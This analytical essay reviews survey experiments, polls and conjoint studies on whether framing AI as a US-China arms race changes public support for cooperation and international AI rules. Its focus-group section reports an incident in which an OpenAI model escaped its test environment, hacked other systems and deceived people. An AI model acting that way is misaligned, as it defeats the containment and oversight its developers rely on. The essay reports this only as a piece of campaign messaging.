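"No significant effect" on cooperation is a statement about what 2,000 people can reveal. The answers in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of about 1.1 points. With roughly 500 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is then about 0.07. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

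$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{1.1^2}{500}+\frac{1.1^2}{500}}\approx 0.2$$

The smallest effect this experiment could reliably detect was about 0.2 points on the scale from −2 to 2, or about 9 percentage points in the share agreeing. If a message had lowered support for cooperation by 6 percentage points, which would matter a good deal in politics, the experiment would have missed it about half the time. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 2,000 people in each group, which would make the whole sample four times as large.

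The nationalism text is estimated to have lowered support for cooperation by about 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Its effect was almost certainly smaller than the falls of 0.3 and 0.6 points that Nguyen and colleagues found on the same kind of scale when Americans read that another country would overtake theirs. But it could have lowered support by 0.1 or 0.2 points, or had no effect. The survey report's summary, that the nationalist message "failed to affect Americans' policy preferences", is too strong for these data. Zhang and Dafoe are more careful about the survey as a whole, and call its findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

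In the cooperation answers, the largest of the six differences between pairs of groups was between people who read the war-risks text, who scored 0.61, and those who read the nationalism text, who scored 0.46. This difference of 0.15 is about two standard errors, so it would just pass the usual test for significance if it were the only comparison. But the largest of six differences will often look impressive by chance. The result hints that it matters which message people read, and a bigger study might show that it does.

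### Everyone read about a race

Every group, including the control group, read that an AI arms race was beginning. The control group read nothing further, while other groups also read either that we must win the race or that it could kill us. The experiment therefore allows comparisons between these two messages, and between either message and none. It provides no estimate of how the race frame itself affects support for cooperation, because no group read about American and Chinese AI without being told of a race.

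The 48.5% is the level of support among people who had just been told about an arms race, and nobody knows what it would have been otherwise. The opening sentence could have lowered support by ten points, or raised it, and the results could look the same because the shift would have been equal in all four groups. A fifth group that read only that the two countries "are investing billions of dollars" in powerful AI systems would have shown whether the opening sentence changed support.

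The two statements that respondents rated also contained the framing. The one on cooperation mentioned "the dangers of an AI arms race", even for the nationalism group, and the one on military investment mentioned falling behind China, even for the group that had just been given Musk's warning. All respondents had therefore seen both ideas by their second answer, which probably made the groups more alike.

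Some of the control group had probably read part of the danger message too. Earlier in the questionnaire, each respondent considered five problems drawn at random from a list of thirteen, one of which was preventing the escalation of a US-China AI arms race. Its description contained the warning about accidents and nuclear escalation in almost the same words as the later war-risks text, and 766 of the 2,000 respondents (38%) received it. If the warning had its full effect on those people the first time, and reading it again added nothing, the measured effect would be only about 62% of the true one. This can't apply to the whole text, because the Musk quotation was new to everybody, but it is another reason why the differences between groups could be too small.

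The danger message was also unlikely to be news to many respondents. Of those 766 people, 75% said that it was very or somewhat important for companies and governments to manage the arms race carefully, and on average they put the chance that it would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at 60%. They rated most of the other twelve problems about as highly. The nationalism text, which warned that China might get there first, may likewise have added little for people who already thought China was at least level with the United States. In a separate question, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

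All of these texts describe a military race involving weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Much of the race talk since 2018 has been about companies, jobs and economic leadership, and the experiment provides no evidence on the effects of that framing.

### Musk, Hawking and an unnamed official

Each text ended with a quotation, but the people quoted were not equally well known. Musk and Hawking were among the most famous people in technology and science. The winning message quoted an unnamed National Security Council official, whose words came from a memo that Axios' *Scoop* (2018) had published a little over four months before the survey.

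The memo proposed that the government build a national 5G mobile network as a defense against China. The line about an AI arms race was part of the case for the network, and DatacenterDynamics' *Trump administration mulls nationalizing 5G network citing Chinese threat* called the link between the network and AI "debatable". Respondents weren't told any of this. They may have cared less about what an anonymous official said than about what Musk said. If so, the experiment partly compares the effects of the speakers, not just of their messages.

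The survey also used somewhat tidied quotations. Musk's warning came from a tweet of September 4, 2017, reproduced in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (Gajanan, 2017). The tweet ended with "imo" ("in my opinion"), which the survey version left out. Hawking's words came from a speech in Lisbon in November 2017. In a passage quoted by UPI (2017), Hawking was openly uncertain whether AI would help humanity infinitely, sideline it or destroy it.

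The war-risks and common-humanity texts share their first paragraph, so comparing them isolates the effect of the quotation. On military investment, the group that read Musk's quotation scored 0.45, while the group that read Hawking's scored 0.60, almost the same as the control group. The shared paragraph about accidental nuclear escalation therefore can't by itself explain the one significant result. The experiment can't distinguish between several possible explanations: the words "World War Three" may have affected readers, Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the alarm, people may have been reacting to Musk personally, or the war-risks group may have happened to include more people who already opposed military spending.

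Repeating the study with the same Musk quotation would now test something different, because Musk has since served in the Trump administration and many Americans have strong feelings about him that they did not have in 2018.

Respondents read each message only once, in the middle of a survey with dozens of questions that half of them finished within 13 minutes. There is no evidence that even the war-risks effect lasted until the next day. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces or videos, which might persuade people more than a few lines of text. But politicians who talk about winning the race do so hundreds of times, and that repeated exposure is hard to reproduce in a survey.

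### Many people wanted both policies

Support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for an arms build-up, though one would expect people who favored one to oppose the other. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other, and 0 means that one answer is almost no help in predicting the other.

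The survey report adds that 29% of those who favored cooperation also favored military investment, but this figure does not fit the correlation. About half of all respondents supported military investment, so if the two answers are nearly unrelated, about half of those who favored cooperation should have supported it too. The 29% is more likely the share of all respondents who agreed with both statements.

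In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends with Baobao Zhang*, Zhang said that respondents "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off" between the two policies. The interviewer, Ariel Conn, wondered if respondents were being hopeful instead, and Zhang replied that this needed more research.

A third possibility is that people who agreed with both statements were being sensible. During the Cold War, the United States built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union. Someone who thinks that only an agreement can stop the race might well want to keep up with China until there is one, or believe that China will bargain seriously only with a strong rival. Zhang and Dafoe included drawbacks in both statements, so anyone who agreed with both had at least been told that military investment could worsen the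 race.

A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Both statements invited agreement, so this habit would make the two answers more similar and hide some real opposition between them. Asking people to choose between the policies would have avoided the problem.

The weak correlation limits what one can infer from the war-risks result. Most of the effect was lower support for military AI, which doesn't imply more support for working with China. The war-risks group rated cooperation 0.16 points above military investment, while the control group rated it 0.06 points below. Zhang and Dafoe also concluded that people in the war-risks group were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive, because the correlation in that group was −0.12. But it was −0.06 in the control group, and with 500 people in each group, a difference that small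 could easily be due to chance.

### Where Americans expected cooperation to be possible

After the experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on particular AI problems. Each respondent considered three problems drawn at random from a list of five. The average answers ranged from 40% to 48%:

| Problem | Average estimated likelihood of cooperation |
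|---|---|
| Making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 48% |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | about 45% |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | about 43% |
| Guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose jobs to automation | about 40% |
| Preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties | 40% |

Zhang and Dafoe report the highest and lowest figures, and the other three can be calculated from their tables. They found the low figure for surveillance unsurprising, given how differently the two governments treat human rights. The highest figure, for safety, is more encouraging for AI treaties because safety is the problem closest to what they would cover. Still, only 28% of those asked put the chance of cooperation on safety above 60%, and 32% put it below 40%.

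These answers are predictions rather than preferences, so someone who badly wanted a ban on autonomous weapons but thought it had no chance would have given a low likelihood. The predictions still matter for support, because in a stag hunt people should favor restraint only if they think the other side is likely enough to join in. An average near 50% means that many Americans were unsure about that in 2018. The averages may also partly reflect indecision, because the middle answer, "equally likely as unlikely", was the most common one for all five problems.

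The survey covered only Americans. In a later talk, Zhang described plans to run a new version in the United States, the European Union and China at the same time, and warned against people who "drum up a potential AI arms race" by talking as if competition were the only thing that matters. In 2025, Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* pointed to a shortage of data tracking opinion on AI over time, which makes it hard to judge how much opinion has changed since the 2018 survey.

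## Other experiments with rivals, crises and risk messages

Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment read that an arms race was beginning, so their results can't isolate the effect of news about a rival. *AI on the Battlefield?* comes closer to doing so. It surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons increased support for the weapons. But competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

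This is the most direct test since 2019, and its result is evidence against the idea that a rival's progress makes people less supportive of limits. The result also fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that support for military AI was almost unrelated to support for working with China.

The strength of the "did not change" result again depends on the sample size. If the 2,500 respondents formed three equal groups (no news, news about rivals, news about allies), the study could reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points between two of them, but it would miss a 4-point drop more than half the time.

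The study concludes that security concerns can override people's opposition to taboo weapons. The result for allies makes this less certain, because a British weapon poses little threat to Americans. Respondents may have taken other countries' programs as a sign that the weapons are becoming normal, or they may dislike falling behind any country. They also learned a new fact, so the experiment doesn't isolate a framing effect. The experiment was also about weapons, and someone could support limits on battlefield AI whatever China does but still resist a cap on the commercial systems that American companies sell.

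### The adversary question

The rise in support for weapons is an older finding. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an article on how far opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, and defended it against a critic in a blog post, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz later told students that Americans were more likely to support autonomous weapons if told that the weapons would protect US forces or that other nations were developing them. He said people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries already had the technology.

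Two large polls suggest that many people have qualms about developing AI for warfare even if adversaries are doing so. In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked a similar pair of questions in 2025, and Vigers and Lall report the results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

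| Survey and condition | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018, no condition | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings 2018, adversaries developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup 2025, no condition | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup 2025, other nations developing them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 points in the first survey and by 14 in the second, which took place seven years later, after ChatGPT's release. The undecided share hardly changed in either, so on balance the gains came from people who had been opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support in the Gallup survey of 3,128 adults rose by 13 points, to 25%. The headline names China, but the poll asked about other nations in general.

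Neither organization reports assigning the two wordings at random. Brookings lists them as questions 9 and 10 of the same questionnaire. Asking the same people both questions avoids chance differences between groups, but the first question can affect answers to the second. Someone who has just opposed AI weapons can easily take a follow-up question about adversaries having them as an invitation to reconsider. The 15-point difference therefore shows what people say they would want under a stated condition. It might have been smaller or larger if a random half of the sample had seen only the second question.

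A poll by the technology think tank ITIF (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the word "enemies" always has this effect. It found that 21% of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons and another 49% wanted to research but not deploy them, so 70% favored at least research. When a separate question mentioned defending against enemies who might use such weapons, 71% supported research and development. Apparently, most people who could accept research did so without any mention of an enemy.

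Neither Brookings nor Gallup asked whether the United States should sign a treaty if adversaries were arming. Support for such a treaty is high when people are simply asked about it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 74% want the United States to work for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency monitoring and enforcing it. If that figure and Gallup's 53% describe the same public, at least 27% of Americans would match other countries' weapons and also want to ban them.

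America's New Majority Project wrote that the threat of China leading in AI "can soften support for restrictions" at home. It based this on a single poll question, in which a plurality rated a Chinese lead in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The question compared two worries but didn't test whether hearing about either one changes people's views on restrictions. The same poll found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

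### When a rival owns the technology

*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zhang and Zu, describes an experiment that instead varied who owned a technology. In it, 199 Americans read about a technology that was spreading quickly among consumers. Zhang and Zu randomly varied whether it was AI or electric vehicles, whether it was advanced or average, and whether it belonged to an American firm, a friendly country or a competitor. Respondents then said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use.

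Foreign ownership lowered support by about 0.6 points, on answers with a standard deviation of 1.1. Whether rivalry mattered is much less clear. One table on the poster shows people preferring a friendly country's technology to a competitor's by 0.3 points, but the regression results show the same gap in the opposite direction. A mislabeled variable probably explains the discrepancy, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China, which should settle the direction.

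This pilot measured whether people want to use foreign technology. Like the trade experiments, it is therefore more relevant to joint research, in which Americans would rely on Chinese systems, than to mutual limits.

Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, combined surveys and natural experiments from the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Israel, and concluded that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country competes with an adversary in technology. If that holds for AI, telling voters that a race is expensive may do little to make them want to end it. Singer did not test support for AI treaties, though, and a public willing to pay for a race might be just as willing to pay for an agreement.

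### Imagining a crisis

A few small studies ask participants to play the president. In the scenario, advisers report that a Chinese AI system has started to improve itself rapidly. China plans to give the AI control of Chinese systems, including military ones, within days or weeks, and seems to be hiding what it is doing. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike, and the participant has to decide whether to authorize it.

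In the first pilot, 42 people from the chat channel of an online forum where AI risk is a regular topic took part. About half, chosen at random, worked through the scenario. Then everyone estimated the chance of four kinds of US-China cooperation within the next 100 years:

| Event | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
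| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among those who had imagined the crisis, and a combined test gave $p = 0.04$. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the four estimates come from the same people, so one person who is optimistic about diplomacy raises all of them. With about 21 people in each group, two or three such optimists could account for a good part of the difference.

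Like the estimates of likely cooperation in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, these are forecasts, not preferences. Someone who opposes sharing a laboratory with China may still expect a government frightened by a crisis to agree to it. The forecasts therefore don't measure whether a crisis raises support, which would require asking people directly whether they favor cooperation.

Two later studies, with 39 and 40 Americans, did so. One reused the crisis. The other led people through a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, until most concluded they would trust no one. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

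The ratings had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6, and agreement that a joint international project would be better than "a competitive race" averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. The person who ran the studies suggested that public opinion is probably not holding cooperation back. A reader fairly objected that people would say no single country should have sole control over anything. The statement about a joint project is similarly easy to agree with, because it contrasts cooperation with a race and mentions no downside to cooperating.

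The sample size is a more basic problem. With 20 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.89 standard deviations or more. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a shift of 1.3 points. The largest fall that Nguyen and colleagues found among Americans was only a little over half a standard deviation, and a study with 40 people would miss an effect of that size more often than not. So the two null results can't rule out that a crisis changes minds, and the positive result from the pilot could easily disappear in a larger sample.

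Samples this small can reveal only very large differences. In the second crisis study, 90% of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. Each group probably had only ten people, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The two groups' attitudes to cooperation did not differ significantly. It would be worth testing in a larger sample whether people who support striking a Chinese AI project are just as supportive of a joint one.

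Experiments on this subject can use larger samples than these. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment on AI and the economy with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. If researchers split that many people evenly into a group that read about an AI race and a group that did not, they could reliably detect an effect of less than 3 percentage points.

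### How far one article moves opinion

An experiment from May 2024 is a useful benchmark for how large an effect to expect from a message about AI, because its texts were long and named no rival. Three researchers recruited 3,165 Americans to match the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and a third read a 405-word one on how AI could do harm in the same areas.

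The table shows how far each article moved the average answer, compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation of AI | no clear effect | +0.21 |
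| Agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |

The published text reports figures identical to those in the second row for a separate question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One of the two pairs may be a copying mistake.

The researchers call the effects powerful, which is reasonable for beliefs about AI, but opinion on policy moved much less. The article on risks shifted views of what AI will do by 0.80 points and views on regulation by 0.21. On a five-point scale, the shift on regulation would be about 0.14 points, less than Zhang and Dafoe's experiment could reliably detect. If a 400-word article about AI's harms moves support for regulation that little, it is not surprising that a paragraph about an arms race had no detectable effect on support for cooperation.

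Very short messages have even smaller effects. In an earlier American experiment, 59% of people who read a single sentence on AI's promise favored developing it, compared with 55% of those who read a single sentence warning that it could end humanity and 58% of those who read neither.

A flaw in the 2024 experiment could have inflated its results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Impatient people therefore stayed in the control group but were dropped from the other two, which partly undid the randomization. The removals may also explain some of the difference in group sizes, which were 1,330 in the control group and 829 and 877 in the others. The readers who remained were the most attentive ones, whereas most voters encounter race talk in a headline or part of a television clip.

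Bad news shifted people's views about two or three times as much as good news. Messages about danger won't necessarily have more effect than messages about winning, though, because a message about winning isn't always good news. The leaked memo in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, for instance, warned of a loss. Researchers would learn more about the race frame by comparing two fears, a Chinese lead and an uncontrollable system, than by comparing hope with fear.

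The 2024 article is also of limited use for predicting support for treaties, because its only policy question was about federal regulation. A reader who came away wanting stricter American rules might also want a treaty, or might think American rules are enough.

Messages about risk may work similarly in different countries. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied what people read about the risk of autonomous weapons hitting the wrong targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that the public responded similarly to the risk information in all four countries and that the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons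 overall. The experiment involved battlefield enemies rather than technological competitors, so it is weak evidence about the effect of describing AI as a race with China. It does suggest that warnings about AI's dangers may also influence the Chinese public. However, in a nine-country survey of opinion on military AI, people who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of its military use.

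### Officials and focus groups

Voters don't ratify treaties, and a message that fails with the public might still work on politicians, who have their own reasons not to look weak. A two-wave survey of American local policymakers, conducted in 2022 and 2023, found that a majority supported government oversight of AI and that many felt poorly informed about it. Officials who feel poorly informed may be open to persuasion by either message. But the survey tracked opinions before and after ChatGPT's release, and local officials don't vote on treaties with China, so it doesn't estimate how a competition message would affect the senators who do.

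The newest evidence on how the public responds to a whole argument comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they are reacting as they listen.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed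 real to them.

The firm credits the incident for the change, which is plausible. But the two rounds took place weeks apart, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Without random assignment, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from each edit. By contrast, among the texts Zhang and Dafoe tested in 2018, only the one that quoted Musk had a significant effect.

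The script also listed stronger US export controls on AI chips as a remedy, so it combined a message about shared danger with a measure aimed at rivals. The conservatives in these groups worried more than the liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States.

Some of the conservative men objected, as Bessent had to a pause, that if the United States regulates itself, nothing will bind China. Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A few men in a focus group can't show how common that view is, but their answers show that fear of China cheating can be a reason to want a treaty, provided the treaty binds China too.

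## Choice experiments on the design of international AI rules

For some of the conservative men in the 2026 focus groups, support for AI rules depended on whether the rules would bind China. A choice experiment measures how much such details matter in a large sample. Participants choose between proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers calculate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

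Two teams have run choice experiments on AI rules, one in seven countries and one in six. Their results are the best available evidence on what kind of agreement people want and how American and Chinese preferences differ from those in other countries. But neither team compared respondents who saw a race frame with respondents who didn't, so the results are only indirect evidence about framing.

### From choices to percentages

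Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between pairs of proposals such as this one:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The rules would come from | government authorities | technology firms |
| The rules would apply at the | national level | international level |

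A single choice can't show whether someone picked Proposal 1 because they care about safety, distrust technology firms, or want their own country to be in charge. But a computer draws the features at random for every pair, so over thousands of pairs the international proposals are about as likely as the national ones to aim at safety and to come from governments. If people still choose the international proposals more often, the reason is either that those proposals are international or chance.

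To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 700 people each judge one pair of proposals. In 150 pairs both proposals are international, and in another 150 both are national. The other 400 pairs contain one of each, and people choose the international proposal in 220 of them.

| | International proposals | National proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in same-level pairs | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
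| Chosen in mixed pairs | 220 of 400 | 180 of 400 |
| Chosen overall | 370 of 700 (52.9%) | 330 of 700 (47.1%) |

The two percentages in the last row are called marginal means. The difference between them, 5.7 percentage points, is the effect of making a proposal international. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, gave political scientists the formal version of this measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it is

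$$\text{AMCE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar{Y}(\text{international},A)-\bar{Y}(\text{national},A)\right]$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the probability that people choose a proposal and $A$ stands for its other features, averaged over all their random combinations.

The effect looks smaller than the preference behind it. International rules won the mixed pairs by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points, but the same-level pairs are always a draw and pull the effect down to 5.7. The invented example uses the same proportion of same-level pairs as Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. They never showed two identical proposals, which leaves seven possible opponents for any proposal, three of them at the same level. One can therefore convert their effects back into the share of mixed pairs that international rules won:

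$$\text{share won}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{7}{8}\times\text{AMCE}$$

An effect combines how many people care about a feature with how much they care, so even this share is not the percentage of people who prefer international rules. The hypothetical result would be the same if 90% of people ignored the level and the other 10% always picked the international proposal.

### National or international rules in seven countries

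The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each country. Lundgren and Tallberg released the results in July 2026. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, including that people would prefer international to national rules.

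On average they did, but only slightly. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. The last column uses the conversion above.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government | International instead of national | Mixed pairs won by international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 | 56% |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 | 55% |
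| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 | 54% |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 | 54% |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 | 53% |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 | 50% |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 | 46% |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 | 53% |

Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no statistically significant preference at the 5% level. The Chinese and Indian estimates for safety and the Indian and South African estimates for firms were also not significant. The South African, Indian and British estimates are less precise than the rest because few people with little education joined the online panels there, and some of those who did count as 16 or 17 people each in the weighted results.

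People can prefer national rules to international ones without opposing a treaty. In the pooled sample, making a proposal international raised its rating by only 0.06 points on a 7-point scale, and even proposals with less popular features were rated above the midpoint on average. Chinese respondents rated all proposals more highly than respondents elsewhere, although Lundgren and Tallberg suspect that this reflects how people in China use rating scales. Many Chinese respondents probably found international rules acceptable and national rules somewhat better.

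The wording also matters. Before choosing, all respondents read that national rules are "set nationally by each country" and international ones "agreed internationally by many countries". The national option therefore described a world in which every country regulates AI at home, not a race without rules. If the countries' rules matched, that world would be much like the shared safety standards that some people propose instead of a treaty. Neither option mentioned China, the United States, inspections, or any loss of national advantage.

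Leaving a proposal vague can affect support for it. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that international majorities rejected a world government only when the proposal was unspecified and each country counted equally. Vagueness may also have affected support for "international" AI rules, which respondents had to picture for themselves.

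### How to read the American zero

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment could easily have missed a real effect on support for cooperation. The American estimate here is much more precise, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +1.7 points, so any average preference among Americans for either level is very weak.

An average effect near zero can hide strong opinions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that a narrow interval around zero shows only that a feature has little effect on average. If international rules attracted half of Americans and repelled the other half equally strongly, the average effect would be zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. The difference would matter in a Senate debate, because senators are free to decide when the public is indifferent but not when it is divided.

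The other American results suggest that whether rules are national or international would seldom decide which proposal people choose. Based on the published estimates, Americans would choose a proposal for international safety rules written by governments over a random alternative 60.0% of the time. The figure is 59.6% for the national version of the same proposal, but only 42.8% for a national proposal to promote innovation, also written by governments. Americans would therefore probably favor international safety rules over national rules to promote innovation, and making the safety rules international would not reduce their support.

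In China, the same three proposals got 53.9%, 57.9% and 56.6%. The national level slightly outweighed the safety goal there, but people still chose the international safety proposal more than half the time.

These calculations assume that the effects of the features add up, which Lundgren and Tallberg tested in the pooled sample and found to be a reasonable approximation. A bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary respondents take "strengthening technological innovation in AI" to mean anything like winning a race. Someone could be lukewarm about innovation in general and still hate the idea of China getting ahead.

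### Warfare, and a preference that moves

Support for international rules was strongest for warfare. Making a proposal international raised its chance of being chosen by 5.0 points there, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The researchers attribute this to military AI having the most obvious effects across borders.

The warfare questions also come closest to containing a race frame. They began with a short text saying that some people see AI as a way to gain battlefield advantages, while others worry about human responsibility, "arms races" and the laws of war. The comparison can't show whether the higher figure came from the text's message of danger or from the subject of weapons itself, because everyone read the text and the three subjects differ in much more than whether an arms race was mentioned.

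The preference for international rules also changed during the survey. The three subjects appeared in random order, and the effect of the international level was 2.8 points larger in the last block than in the first, a difference almost as large as the average effect. The middle block showed no such increase. People may have become more internationalist as they thought about the issue, or they may have grown tired and fallen back on one simple rule for choosing. Either way, a preference that apparently shifted this much after a few minutes of questions should be fairly easy for a message to change.

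Inattentive respondents are a lesser concern. Only 61% of respondents, and 57% in the United States, passed a trick question that checked whether they were reading to the end, but the preferences were slightly stronger when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed.

### Who prefers international rules

Before the experiment, respondents rated how far they agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty, a direct measure of internationalism. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who agreed (5 to 7 on the scale) with people who disagreed (1 to 3) and left out those in the middle.

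Respondents who agreed with trading sovereignty for cooperation clearly preferred international AI rules to national ones. Surprisingly, those who disagreed had essentially no preference on average, rather than consistently choosing national rules. They may not have thought that AI rules threatened their country's sovereignty, or they may have paid more attention to the other two features.

This result is partly to be expected, because someone who favors working with other countries on global problems in general will probably favor it on AI too, unless AI seems to be an exception. The finding does show that internationalists still didn't treat AI as an exception in December 2025, after years of talk about an AI race.

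The comparison shows only who prefers international rules when nobody has tried to persuade them, so it doesn't show that nationalists react more strongly to framing AI as a race. When Yeung and Xu warned Americans about China, respondents' internationalism made no clear difference to how they reacted.

Other divisions among respondents made little difference to whether they preferred national or international rules. Left and right did not differ much, but the survey defined them by three economic questions about incomes, ownership and welfare. That definition leaves out views of foreign rivals, so the result doesn't prove that Republicans and Democrats agree. People with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs also had about the same preference as people with none of these. People who saw AI as risky wanted safety much more, but their concern had less effect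 on whether they chose national or international rules. They apparently didn't much mind whether their own country or many countries together made AI safe, so alarm about AI may not turn into support for treaties by itself.

### Who writes the rules, who joins and who enforces them

A real agreement needs an author, members and some way to deal with cheats. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, varied all of these in a larger experiment. Between June and August 2024, the polling firm Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, which together accounted for more than 75% of global investment in AI development. Each proposal was for an international agreement with four random features:

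| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part, out of 195 | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who writes the proposal | the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Subject | user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

There are 480 possible proposals. Each respondent sees at most a handful, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature without testing every combination.

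Respondents most strongly preferred broad membership. They also preferred agreements written by the UN and wanted some form of enforcement. Of the six subjects, they favored the protection of user data. These preferences are moderate: the marginal means in every country's chart lie roughly between 40% and 60%, so no single feature determines whether respondents support an agreement.

The finding on membership fits the argument that people want everyone to stop together, since a pact among 40 countries leaves 155 free to continue. But respondents were told only how many countries would join, and for someone worried about a race, which countries join matters more. A 160-country agreement without China would not address an American's main worry, while a pact between just the United States and China might address most of it. Respondents who chose 160 members may have assumed that these included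 the major powers.

Support for enforcement fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Before seeing the data, Gallego and colleagues thought some publics might dislike strong enforcement because it takes power from their own government. The overall result suggests that this objection did not dominate. But the experiment did not specify what enforcement would involve, and people may support it more in the abstract than if it meant foreign inspectors in American data centers.

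### Leadership by a rival

The feature most relevant to rivalry is who makes the proposal. If people see AI as a contest between the United States and China, Americans should prefer an American proposal to a Chinese one, Chinese respondents should prefer the reverse, and both gaps should be wider than those in Germany or Japan. Gallego and colleagues plotted reactions to American and Chinese leadership separately for each country, but they printed no numbers on the charts. The only one of these results that their slides on the study describe in words is that people preferred UN leadership "across countries".

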